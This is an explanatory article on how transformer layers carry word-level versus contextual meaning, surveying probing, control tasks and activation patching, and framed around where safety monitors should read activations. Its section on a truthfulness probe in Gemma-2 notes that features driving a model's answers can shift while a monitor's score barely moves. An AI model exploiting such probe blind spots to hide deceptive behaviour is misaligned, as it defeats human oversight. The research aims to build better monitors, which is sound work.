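# Lexical and contextual meaning across transformer depth: what early layers carry and where monitors should read

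## What are the residual stream, relative depth, and lexical and contextual meaning?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. At the bottom of the stack, the vector depends only on the token and its position. Near the top, it contains enough information from the surrounding text to predict the next token. Somewhere in between, the vector for a word like "bank" begins to differ depending on whether the text is about a river or a loan.

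Where in the stack this happens matters to people who build monitors, which are classifiers that read a model's vectors as it runs to flag harmful or deceptive behaviour. A monitor placed too low might react to vocabulary alone, and flag a history lesson about poisoners along with a request for poison. A simple rule, such as that the first fifteen percent of the layers carry words and the rest carry meaning in context, would make placement easy if it held, but only measurements could justify that number because nothing in the transformer's design singles it out.

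### From token to residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer is a lookup table with one row per entry, and the row for a token becomes its starting vector. Word order has to enter somehow too. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the simplest method, in which the model adds a row from a second table that it indexes by position:

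h(0) = E[token] + P[position]

Other models have no second table and compute relative position inside each layer's attention step, so their h(0) depends only on the token.

After the embedding layer comes a stack of blocks, which most papers call layers. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of the current token's query with another token's key and dividing by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, which another matrix maps back to the width of the original vector. A block runs many of these attention "heads" in parallel. In causal models, which generate text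 from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. It expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step known as layer normalisation, the update at one position is

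h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l+1) + MLP(l+1)

where h(l) is the vector after l layers. The attention term depends on the vectors h(l) at this position and at every position it may attend to. The MLP term depends on this position alone, after the attention output has gone in. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the update in the same form for the standard design, and also unrolls it:

h(l) = h(0) + the sum of all attention and MLP outputs from layers 1 to l

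In the unrolled sum, the original embedding is still a term at the top of the network. Elhage and colleagues observe that information in the stream stays in its subspace until a later layer actively removes it, and they saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read. The same vector can therefore hold both the word and its context in different directions, and how long the word stays readable depends on what the layers learned to erase or obscure.

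### Why context is absent at depth 0%

Consider two sentences:

> He fished in the river and slept on the bank.
>
> He asked for a loan and wrote to the bank.

"Bank" is the tenth word in both sentences. If the tokenizer keeps every word whole, the model looks up the same row of the embedding table and the same position for each, so the two starting vectors are identical. Any classifier that reads only these vectors must return the same answer for both. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) build an instrument on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. The instrument gathers occurrences of "bank" from Wikipedia articles on banking and on rivers. The embedding layer assigns them all the same vector, apart from differences due to position, so any gap between the two groups in later layers must come from the surrounding text.

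The starting vector for "bank" still reflects some blend of the word's two meanings, because training shaped the token's row over all the sentences in which it occurred. But the vector doesn't determine which meaning applies in a particular sentence.

Jurafsky and Martin note that attention is the only component that takes input from other tokens, while layer normalisation and the MLP each handle a single vector. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers can only predict the next token from the present one, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token. One layer of attention adds patterns of the form "A … B C", where an earlier A changes what is likely to come after B. For example, an earlier "river" could make "erosion" more likely than "account" after "bank".

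Context can therefore arrive in the first layer, and from any distance, since a head in a causal model can usually read every earlier token directly. At that point the other positions hold only their own embeddings, which limits what the head can read. The first layer can pass "river" to "bank", but the fact that the man who fished is also the man who slept depends on several words together, so some layer has to compute it before a later layer can pass it on. The architecture fixes only one boundary between lexical and contextual meaning, at depth 0%, and what happens above that depends on what the model learned.

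Word order further limits causal models. In "The bank was steep", nothing before "bank" hints at a river, so no layer can represent the riverside meaning at that position. That information can only appear at later tokens. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, attends in both directions and does not have this limit. Marques and colleagues warn that weaker separation of senses in a causal model may therefore reflect the word's position rather than lower sensitivity to context.

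### Relative depth, and how papers count layers

Models vary widely in their number of layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined 25 models with between 12 and 48 layers, and the largest version of GPT-3 has 96. Relative depth, the number of layers completed as a percentage of the total, puts these models on one scale. The embedding is at 0%, the output of the last layer is at 100%, and the vector after four layers of a 32-layer model is at 12.5%.

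Papers number layers differently. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) places the embedding in "the first layer". Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, number the embedding 0, so a model with L layers has L + 1 vectors per token. Other papers leave out the embedding and start from the output of the first block. "The activation at layer 5" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the input to the fifth block, which is the output of the fourth, or the output of the fifth.

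Miscounting by one layer shifts relative depth by about three percentage points in a 32-layer model, which seldom matters, but by more than eight in a 12-layer model. In the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers, "layer 2" is at 17% depth if the count starts with the first block and at 8% if it starts with the embedding, so the two conventions put it on opposite sides of 15%. A claim about early layers in a small model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses.

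### Four things that "meaning" can refer to

Claims that a layer "encodes meaning" run together several kinds of information, which the two sentences about the bank pull apart.

| Information | River sentence | Loan sentence | Available at depth 0%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | the vocabulary entry "bank" | the same | yes |
| Lexical meaning | the noun "bank" with its range of possible meanings | the same | yes, if the word is a single token |
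| Word sense | the land beside a river | a lender | no |
| Wider context | a man is outdoors, asleep | a man needs money | no |

A token's identity is its entry in the vocabulary. "Bank", "bank" and "banks" may be three unrelated entries, although they share a lexical meaning, which is whatever a word contributes regardless of its context. Li and Subramani test for something close to lexical meaning with pairs like "walk" and "walked". They use one set of classifiers to identify the dictionary word behind either form and another to identify the grammatical ending. If the tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces, none of which is the whole word, they read the vector of the last piece.

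"Contextual meaning" covers both word sense and wider context, since both depend on other tokens. In "He asked for a loan in his dead brother's name and wrote to the bank," the bank is still a lender, but the letter is now part of a fraud. A monitor needs information about the fraud. At a given layer, the vector for "bank" may distinguish lenders from riversides without carrying any information about the fraud, so evidence that a layer represents word sense is not enough to show that it represents deception.

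### Linear probes

Most of what researchers know about depth comes from linear probes. Suppose someone collects m occurrences of "bank", labels each one "river" or "lender", and records the residual-stream vector of each at some layer. Stacked up, the vectors form a matrix X with m rows and d columns, d being the width of the stream. A second matrix Y has a column for each label, with a 1 for the right label and a 0 elsewhere. The version that Li and Subramani use, ridge regression, finds the weights in one step:

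W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. For new occurrences, the prediction is XW, and the column with the highest score gives the label. The language model itself doesn't change. Repeating this at every layer produces a curve of accuracy against depth. For the sense of "bank", the curve must start at the accuracy of always guessing the more frequent sense, apart from any effect of information in the word's position. The curve for token identity starts at or near 100%.

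Information is decodable if a probe can recover it. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) caution that their probes may miss patterns that are present, and that the patterns the probes do find may play any role in the model, or none. Probes can also memorise individual words, so researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are random.

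### The picture inherited from BERT and GPT-2

Probing studies between 2018 and 2020 described the bottom layers as carrying the surface form of words, the middle layers syntax, and the top layers semantics. This account is still the common starting point. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) gave an early version in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*. They trained language models of three designs, including a transformer. In each, they found word structure at the embedding layer, local syntax in the lower layers, and links such as the one between a pronoun and its noun in the upper layers.

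Tenney and colleagues then tested BERT on eight labelling tasks. Parts of speech came in the earliest layers, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The order was the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions, and each task appeared at roughly the same fraction of the total depth. This is the best early reason to use relative depth, though it rests on two sizes of one model.

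Their detailed results are less tidy than the slogan. About 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct from the embeddings, before any context. Semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. Their two ways of locating a task also gave different results. When they gave the probe one more layer at a time, many tasks improved most over layers 1 to 7 of 24 (4% to 29% of depth), since shallow cues are enough for easy cases. When the probe could use all the layers freely, it put most weight on layers 9 to 20 (38% to 83%). The order of tasks could also reverse in single sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "toronto" is ambiguous much as "bank" is, probes on the lower layers labelled it a city. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only in later layers, after the semantic role was clear.

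The three-tier wording comes from *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019). They tested 12-layer BERT on ten properties of whole sentences, and the accuracies for six of these properties show that the tiers have no sharp boundaries.

| What the probe predicts | Tier | Layer 1 (8%) | Best layer | Layer 12 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9% | 96.2%, layer 3 (25%) | 69.5% |
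| Which words are present | surface | 24.9% | 69.8%, layer 4 (33%) | 49.1% |
| Sequence of main phrases | syntax | 63.6% | 84.1%, layer 7 (58%) | 76.5% |
| Whether word order is disturbed | syntax | 50.3% | 87.0%, layer 9 (75%) | 86.4% |
| Tense | semantics | 82.2% | 90.0%, layer 9 (75%) | 89.5% |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | semantics | 53.9% | 78.7%, layer 9 (75%) | 74.9% |

Tense counts as semantic here and is mostly readable after one layer, although it peaks at layer 9. Word order, which counts as syntax, and the swapped clauses peak at the same layer. The row on which words are present points to a third of depth, but only for the summary token that BERT places in front of the sentence, which is where Jawahar and colleagues took their vectors. Attention has to carry information about the words to that token, while each word's own position holds that information from the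 start.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, dispensed with probes and measured geometry. For each word w that appeared in at least five different sentences, Ethayarajh computed its self-similarity at layer l:

SelfSim(w) = the average of cos(h_j(l), h_k(l)) over all pairs of different occurrences j and k

Self-similarity is 1 when a word's vectors are identical across contexts, and lower when context makes them differ. Raw scores are misleading in the upper layers because all vectors there point in similar directions. In the last layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's causal model of 2019, even two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words. After that correction, self-similarity fell from lower to higher layers in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network, and was close to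 zero at the top of GPT-2. At any layer, a single fixed vector per word could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's vectors.

Word senses don't fully explain this variation, because the words whose vectors varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which have hardly any distinct senses. Context changes a vector in many ways besides selecting a sense, such as riverside or lender for "bank". Self-similarity also doesn't show what the differences represent. Jurafsky and Martin point out that near the top of a causal model the residual stream usually represents the following token, so some of the divergence in GPT-2's last layers probably concerns the next word rather than the meaning of the current one.

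As Li and Subramani remark, this layered picture rests on first-generation models. BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas most of today's large models learned to predict each token only from the tokens before it. That difference appears to affect the depth at which representations change. Jiang and colleagues ran the same texts through 31 models and located the layer at which the main directions of the representation turn most sharply. On average, this layer was at 56% of depth in models built like BERT, 78% in six causal language models, and 89% in causal models adapted for text search and comparison. They pooled the tokens of each text into one vector, so the figures describe whole texts and give no depth for a single word, but they are reason enough not to assume that BERT's percentages apply to a modern model.

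## How can a probe separate a word's meaning from its context?

A linear probe can score perfectly on a model's embeddings, before any transformer layer has processed them. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes to tell positive from negative sentiment in Gemma 3 1B, a causal model with 26 layers. The 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts consisted of adjectives in fixed templates, and each probe's input was the average of the vectors at all positions in the prompt. At layer 0, the embedding layer, the probe classified every test prompt correctly. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 through almost the whole network and fell to between about 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers.

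To guard against memorisation, Leung had used a vocabulary-disjoint split, in which none of the adjectives in the test prompts appeared in the training prompts. The split made no difference here because words with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. A linear probe gives a vector x the score w·x + b, where w and b are learned, and the sign of the score decides the label. If the embedding of "glorious" is that of "wonderful" plus a small difference δ, the two scores differ only by w·δ, so a probe that has learned from "wonderful" will usually get "glorious" right too.

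Embedding tables hold a good deal of lexical information. In 2025, Grindrod and Grindrod sorted the token embeddings of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, into 200 clusters. The clusters reflected how pleasant, concrete or taboo words are, and the age at which people learn them. So the probe at layer 0 reads lexical meaning, but the model has not yet computed anything from the prompt.

The choice of classes also matters, because an easy contrast can make an early layer seem to carry more information than it does. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* reports that, in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, probes separate very abstract from very concrete words in shallow layers but have more difficulty with finer distinctions.

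Averaging over token positions gives a probe more information about the words in a passage than reading a single position does. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) tests probes for concepts such as ambition in Llama-3-8B. The ambition probe reached 87% on the average of the layer-0 embeddings, before any transformer computation, because that average contains a trace of every word. Probes on the last token alone scored close to 50%, or chance, at layer 0 and rose well above that once later layers had added context.

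### A label that no single word gives away

Leung then redesigned the task so that the embeddings could not solve it. The new prompts combined adjectives with negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. Each adjective and the word "not" now appeared equally often under both labels.

No linear probe on averaged embeddings can capture how "not" reverses the sentiment of an adjective. The probe would have to score "wonderful" above "terrible" when "not" is absent and below it when "not" is present. But each adjective contributes the same fixed amount to the average in both cases, so adding "not" can't change which one scores higher.

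With 192 training and 64 test prompts, probe accuracy rose from exactly 0.500 at layer 0 to 1.000 at layer 8, or 31% of depth. At layers 1 through 7 it was 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73 (layer 4, 15% of depth), 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98. The dip at layer 3 amounts to about five prompts, so the individual steps mean little, but the overall rise is clear. Leung cautions that the curve shows when a probe can read the combined sentiment, and that finding the components that compute it would take further experiments.

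### The embedding layer as a baseline

Few properties lend themselves to such a design, so researchers more often compare each layer with the embedding. The simplest way is to train one probe on each and subtract:

gain at layer l = Perf(h(l)) − Perf(h(0))

Perf is the probe's performance on test data. For Leung's plain sentiment task, the gain is zero or slightly negative at every layer, which is the correct result.

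Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, found a flaw in this method. Suppose a deep layer no longer shows that "bank" is usually a noun but does show when it is a verb, as in "They bank with a rival". Since most occurrences are nouns, the embedding scores higher and the gain is negative, although the layer has information that the embedding lacks. Their remedy is to give the embedding to both probes:

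conditional gain = Perf([h(0); h(l)]) − Perf([h(0); 0])

The brackets denote two vectors joined end to end, and the 0 is a vector of zeros used as padding. A layer's score now reflects the information it adds, with no penalty for information it has dropped.

Conditional probing changed the trend for parts of speech, but not for named entities or the sentiment of whole sentences. In 12-layer RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already in the embedding fades, while the part that depends on context stays readable in much deeper layers. In ELMo, the gap between the two contextual layers shrank from 0.04 bits (0.20 against 0.16) to 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20). An early peak in a probing curve can therefore occur because the vector loses information about the word itself, even while the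 contextual information holds steady.

A baseline can also come from outside the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. The task was to predict what capabilities a user's query calls for, and 220 of the test queries had misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat the bag-of-words classifier on these queries by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the type of capability. The probes were evidently using more than vocabulary, but this result doesn't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms over keywords.

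### Control tasks and selectivity

A good score may also reflect what the probe learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging in ELMo. The real task was to give each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and attached it to all of that word's occurrences. "Bank" might become an adverb everywhere. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since nothing about language predicts them, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

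selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large MLP, a nonlinear probe, scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points higher on random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. However, linear probes miss information that the vectors hold in a nonlinear form. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, an MLP reached 92.3% and the nearest linear equivalent 89.0%.

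Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but clearly lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut for predicting the tag. If so, early layers have an advantage in probe accuracy on any property that correlates with the word itself.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The paper describes a method that reads properties out by prompting the model. This method looked highly selective in the paper's other tests, but on a control task with random labels it scored 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Although the labels are random, each depends on the word, and the vector encodes which word it is. This also helps explain why Li and Subramani found selectivity near zero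 at every depth when probing for dictionary words, since a control task also rewards recognising words.

Selectivity would not have exposed the problem with plain sentiment either. Leung retrained the probe on shuffled labels and got a selectivity of up to 0.73, at layer 3. That implies a control accuracy of about 0.27, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the control was noisy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, and Leung's embeddings did encode sentiment. A control task helps to show whether the information is in the vector, but it can't show whether the information came from context.

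### Keeping the word and changing the context

The most direct test of context keeps the probed token the same and changes only the words before it, as in the two sentences about the bank. A probe that beats chance on this test must be using information from those earlier words.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tightens this design by using versions of a question that differ only in the token at one position. Some of the tests used Ouro, a language model that runs through its layers repeatedly. An ordinary probe for a copied digit in Ouro was perfect on the digit's own token, right about half the time one token later, and at chance from three tokens on. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over ten versions of each question and subtracted that average from each version, which removed everything the versions shared. A probe on the remainder could identify the varied token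 at the position where the answer begins, even in templates it had never seen, so the ordinary probe had missed information about the token that was still present.

The trace behaved like a record of which token had occurred rather than an interpretation of that token. Attention could likewise copy a trace of "river" into the vector for "bank" without the model representing "bank" as a riverside. Testing on new cue words such as "canoe" helps only in part, because "canoe" and "river" also have similar embeddings, so a less direct form of the problem with Leung's adjectives remains. Matched prompts, which researchers have also used to study emotion, give good evidence that information from the context has reached the word's vector. Showing that the model has combined this information with the word's meaning requires a test more like the negation task.

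### Fifty-eight properties of words in ten models

The choice of context affects depth curves even for lexical meaning. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 psycholinguistic features, mostly human ratings of words and response times to them. The features include how concrete a word is, how pleasant it is (its valence), how early people learn it, and measures of how often it occurs. Tikhomirova and Wulff took each word's vector in three ways: with the word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and averaged over 50 sentences from the web.

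At each layer, they fitted ridge regressions on samples of 4,000 words and measured R², the share of variance the probe explains, on words held out from the fit. Selectivity is this R² minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so selectivity is higher than R² and isn't a share of variance. The figures below are averages over all 58 features.

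| Model (layers) | In 50 sentences: first / best / last layer | Alone: first / best / last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (62) | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.67 / 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (24) | 0.66 / 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.60 / 0.50 |
| Mistral Small 24B (40) | 0.65 / 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.63 / 0.52 |
| Phi-4 (40) | 0.65 / 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.39 / 0.59 / 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B (64) | 0.60 / 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.54 / 0.48 |
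| BERT Large (24) | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.59 / 0.48 |
| BGE-M3 (24) | 0.44 / 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.43 / 0.58 / 0.52 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Large (24) | 0.66 / 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.32 |
| Jina-v3 (24) | 0.46 / 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.62 / 0.55 |
| RoBERTa Large (24) | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.32 / 0.52 / 0.47 |

For words in sentences, the first layer has 71% to 96% of the best layer's selectivity, and the curves are fairly flat. Isolated words give lower scores, sharper curves and later peaks. Much of the lexical meaning in Qwen3 can therefore be read at the first layer from words in running text, but someone who probed only isolated words would conclude that it is weak there and builds up in later layers.

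Context may not explain all of this gap. At the first layer, where little or no context has entered, RoBERTa and the five causal models at the top of the table already score 0.12 to 0.29 higher for words in sentences than for isolated words. In the other four models, the difference is at most 0.03. The tokenizers of the six models with the large gap use a different vocabulary entry for a word when a space precedes it, so an isolated "bank" may have a different embedding from "bank" in a sentence, and a rare isolated word may break into more pieces. This could account for much of the difference at the first layer.

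No combination of feature and model had its highest selectivity in the final layer. In the causal models, only 0.86% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. In the five BERT-style models, the share was 7.41%, but it rises to 29.66% if raw R² replaces selectivity, so the evidence against their late layers depends on the measure.

To compare features, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed a centre of mass for each one:

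COM = Σ (l/L) · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

L is the number of layers, and Δ(l) is the selectivity at layer l minus that of the worst layer. A feature that is mostly readable in early layers gets a low value. Lexical properties such as word frequency came before experiential and affective ones such as concreteness and valence. The order was similar across models, with rank correlations above 0.70 between many models of the same type. According to the paper, every correlation for words in sentences is above 0.30, but its matrix includes values of 0.23 and 0.24 between DeBERTa and two causal models. For isolated words, some correlations were close to zero or negative. The ordering is therefore a tendency that depends on the method, and it does not place any property at a fixed percentage of depth.

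All 58 features describe the word itself, not the sentence it appears in. "Bank" has one concreteness rating, whether it means a lender or a riverside, and averaging over 50 sentences removes much of what is specific to each. The study therefore locates lexical meaning. A low layer can be rich in lexical meaning, but it is easiest to read somewhere above the first layer, where context is already mixed in.

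### Predicting activations from features

Two difficulties remain with all these probes. Accuracies for different properties are not on a common scale, and properties correlate, so a probe for nouns may really be recognising words that are usually nouns. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address both by reversing the direction. Their encoding probe takes a set of known features and predicts the model's vector from them. The error measure is unexplained variance:

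UV = residual sum of squares / total sum of squares = 1 − R²

They fit the probe with all the features, remove one group, fit it again and see how much the error grows:

contribution of a group = UV without the group − UV with all groups

If removing grammatical labels but keeping word information doesn't change the error, the labels add nothing beyond the words, no matter how well an ordinary probe can decode the labels.

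In BERT, removing lexical features, for which Shen and colleagues used fixed word vectors from a separate system, increased the error most. But removing grammatical features also increased it, even with the lexical features still in place, so BERT's vectors carry grammatical information that the words alone don't explain. In the speech model wav2vec2, the two kinds of probe ranked speaker and speech sound in opposite orders. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the speech sound contributed more to the vectors than the speaker did.

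A feature group's contribution on the common scale depends partly on how many numbers represent it, since a group with more numbers can explain more variance. The lexical features consisted of 100 numbers per word. When Shen and colleagues cut these to 25 in wav2vec2, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. Comparing the same group across models is therefore safer than ranking different groups. The method is also observational, like every other probe. It estimates how much of the vector a feature accounts for but doesn't test whether the model uses that feature.

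### Information that the model uses

Activation patching tests use directly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, describe the procedure, which for the two bank sentences would go as follows. Run the model on the river sentence and save the vector for "bank" at layer l. Run it on the loan sentence, but at layer l replace the vector for "bank" with the saved one:

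h_loan(l) at "bank" ← h_river(l) at "bank"

The experimenter then lets the remaining layers run and compares the output with that of the normal run. If the model continues as though the man had written to a riverside, the copied vector carried information that affects the output.

Huang and Chang applied patching and linear probes to a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in images, and the two methods disagreed. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the vectors at object positions with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those vectors had no effect. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, yet a swap could change the model's answer from one to two. They tentatively suggest that attention has already copied the needed information from the object positions by the final layers, so nothing later reads them. The same could happen in a language model,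 where a vector for "bank" may still encode the word's sense long after other positions have stopped attending to it.

The outcome of a patch also depends on which output the experimenter measures. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped a language model's internal states while the model reasoned in writing about several candidate answers. The swaps changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. The experiment was exploratory, and the paper warns against concluding that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state.

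In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated what a probe reads from what the model uses, for the kind of probe a monitor might use. They studied a truthfulness probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a little under halfway through the model, while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector into many separately active features, to get 16,384 features. They ranked these by their weight in the probe, and again by how strongly the model's True or False answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

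Removing features that ranked high in both rankings flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the rest. But the probe's own reading shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (24%) than when they removed the shared ones (5%). A monitor can work with information that the model doesn't use, as long as that information correlates with the behaviour. The risk is that the features driving the answer could change while the monitor's score barely moves.

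## How do the first layers assemble tokens into words?

"Bank" is convenient for experiments because most tokenizers keep it whole. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B, a causal model with 32 layers, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, so the embedding layer has no vector for the word and later layers have to build one. In a causal model, that vector has to form at "astern", the only piece that can attend to all the others.

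Researchers call this process detokenization, and some count it as the first of four stages of inference. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, who found early neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the model's tokenizer split the word in two. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the mechanism so far.

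### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter work with words that the tokenizer keeps whole but that an experimenter can also cut by hand. Llama-2-7B has a token for "table", and its tokens "ta" and "ble" spell the same word. Running both versions gives two vectors to compare, one at "table" and one at "ble". Canonicity is their cosine similarity near the top of the network:

canonicity = cos(h_split at the last piece, h_whole at the word)

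Both vectors come from the output of the next-to-last layer, because the last layer reshapes the stream to predict the next token. A canonicity close to 1 means that the vector for the pieces is almost the same as the vector for the whole word.

To test whether this similarity matters for behaviour, Busigin and Pinter compared the model's predictions after the split and whole versions of each word. The most likely next token was the same in 78% of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24% for the lowest fifth. The same word can have one split with high canonicity and another with low canonicity. After ad|vanced, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After advance|d, it treats the final "d" as the start of a new word and predicts "raft" and "iet", which would form "draft" or "diet".

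A split word could reach a vector that differs from the whole word's but still serves later layers well. This would wrongly count as a partial failure under the canonicity measure.

### How "po" and "or" become "poor"

The split po|or has a canonicity of 0.91, compared with 0.48 for err|or. Both end in the token "or" at the same position, so their vectors for "or" start out identical and the difference in canonicity must come from "po" and "err". Busigin and Pinter collected 6,409 such pairs, each with one successful and one failed split. Another 6,254 pairs share the first token instead, such as fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51).

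They then used activation patching to replace the output of a single component, such as one layer's attention, instead of the whole vector. In the example, they copied the component's output at "or" from the po|or run into the err|or run and measured how similar the late vector at "or" became to that of the whole word "poor".

The result is a fraction of the distance between failure and success:

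gap closed = (s_patched − s_failed) / (s_successful − s_failed)

Here s is the similarity to "poor" in the patched run, the unpatched err|or run and the po|or run respectively.

Busigin and Pinter number layers from 0, so their layer 1 is the second of the 32. Patching components of layer 0 had no effect, even though its attention can already reach the earlier piece. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component in the network. On average, similarity to the word from the successful run rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split itself. The patched run also agreed with that word's most likely next token in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. When the attention output came from an unrelated word, agreement was 3.9%.

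Three attention heads account for most of the effect and together close 39% of the gap. They act through their value vectors, the content they copy from the earlier piece, and patching their attention weights changes almost nothing. Their output is only slightly similar to the whole word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, against −0.01 for the other heads. Layer 1 attention therefore gives the position of "or" a signal that is specific to "po" and slightly similar to "poor", rather than a representation of the whole word.

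The MLP of the same layer combines this signal with the last piece. The evidence comes from pairs that share an opening piece, such as "folder" and "food", where "fo" sends nearly the same signal in both words. The two attention outputs in these pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Swapping them closes 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP outputs closes 53%. This 53% matches the earlier attention figure by coincidence; the two results come from different sets of pairs and are not shares of one total. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Doing the same in layer 0 caused similar damage, but beyond layer 3 it made little difference.

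### Assembling a word already uses context

The token "or" is the same vocabulary entry in "poor" and "error", but after two layers, about 6% of the network, its vector depends on the token before it. That dependence is contextual information in the sense used here, so an early layer carries context even if all it has done is assemble tokens into words.

This mechanism also acts between words, but its effect is about eight times stronger inside a word. Busigin and Pinter ran a control with 1,000 two-word sequences arranged like the split pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no single-token version, so they measured similarity to the late vector of the run that supplied the patch, and rescored the split words in the same way. Patching layer 1 attention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary sequences. The 6.2% is an average, so it doesn't show whether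 a pair like "river bank" and "investment bank", in which the earlier word changes the sense of the later one, would behave like "the cat" and "a cat".

The weights of GPT-2 suggest that the model draws no firm line between pieces of words and neighbouring words. Kamoda and colleagues analysed its first attention layer without running any text through it. They split the attention score between two positions i and j into six terms, one of which depends on the two tokens alone, apart from a scaling factor:

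token affinity(i, j) = e_i W eⱼᵀ

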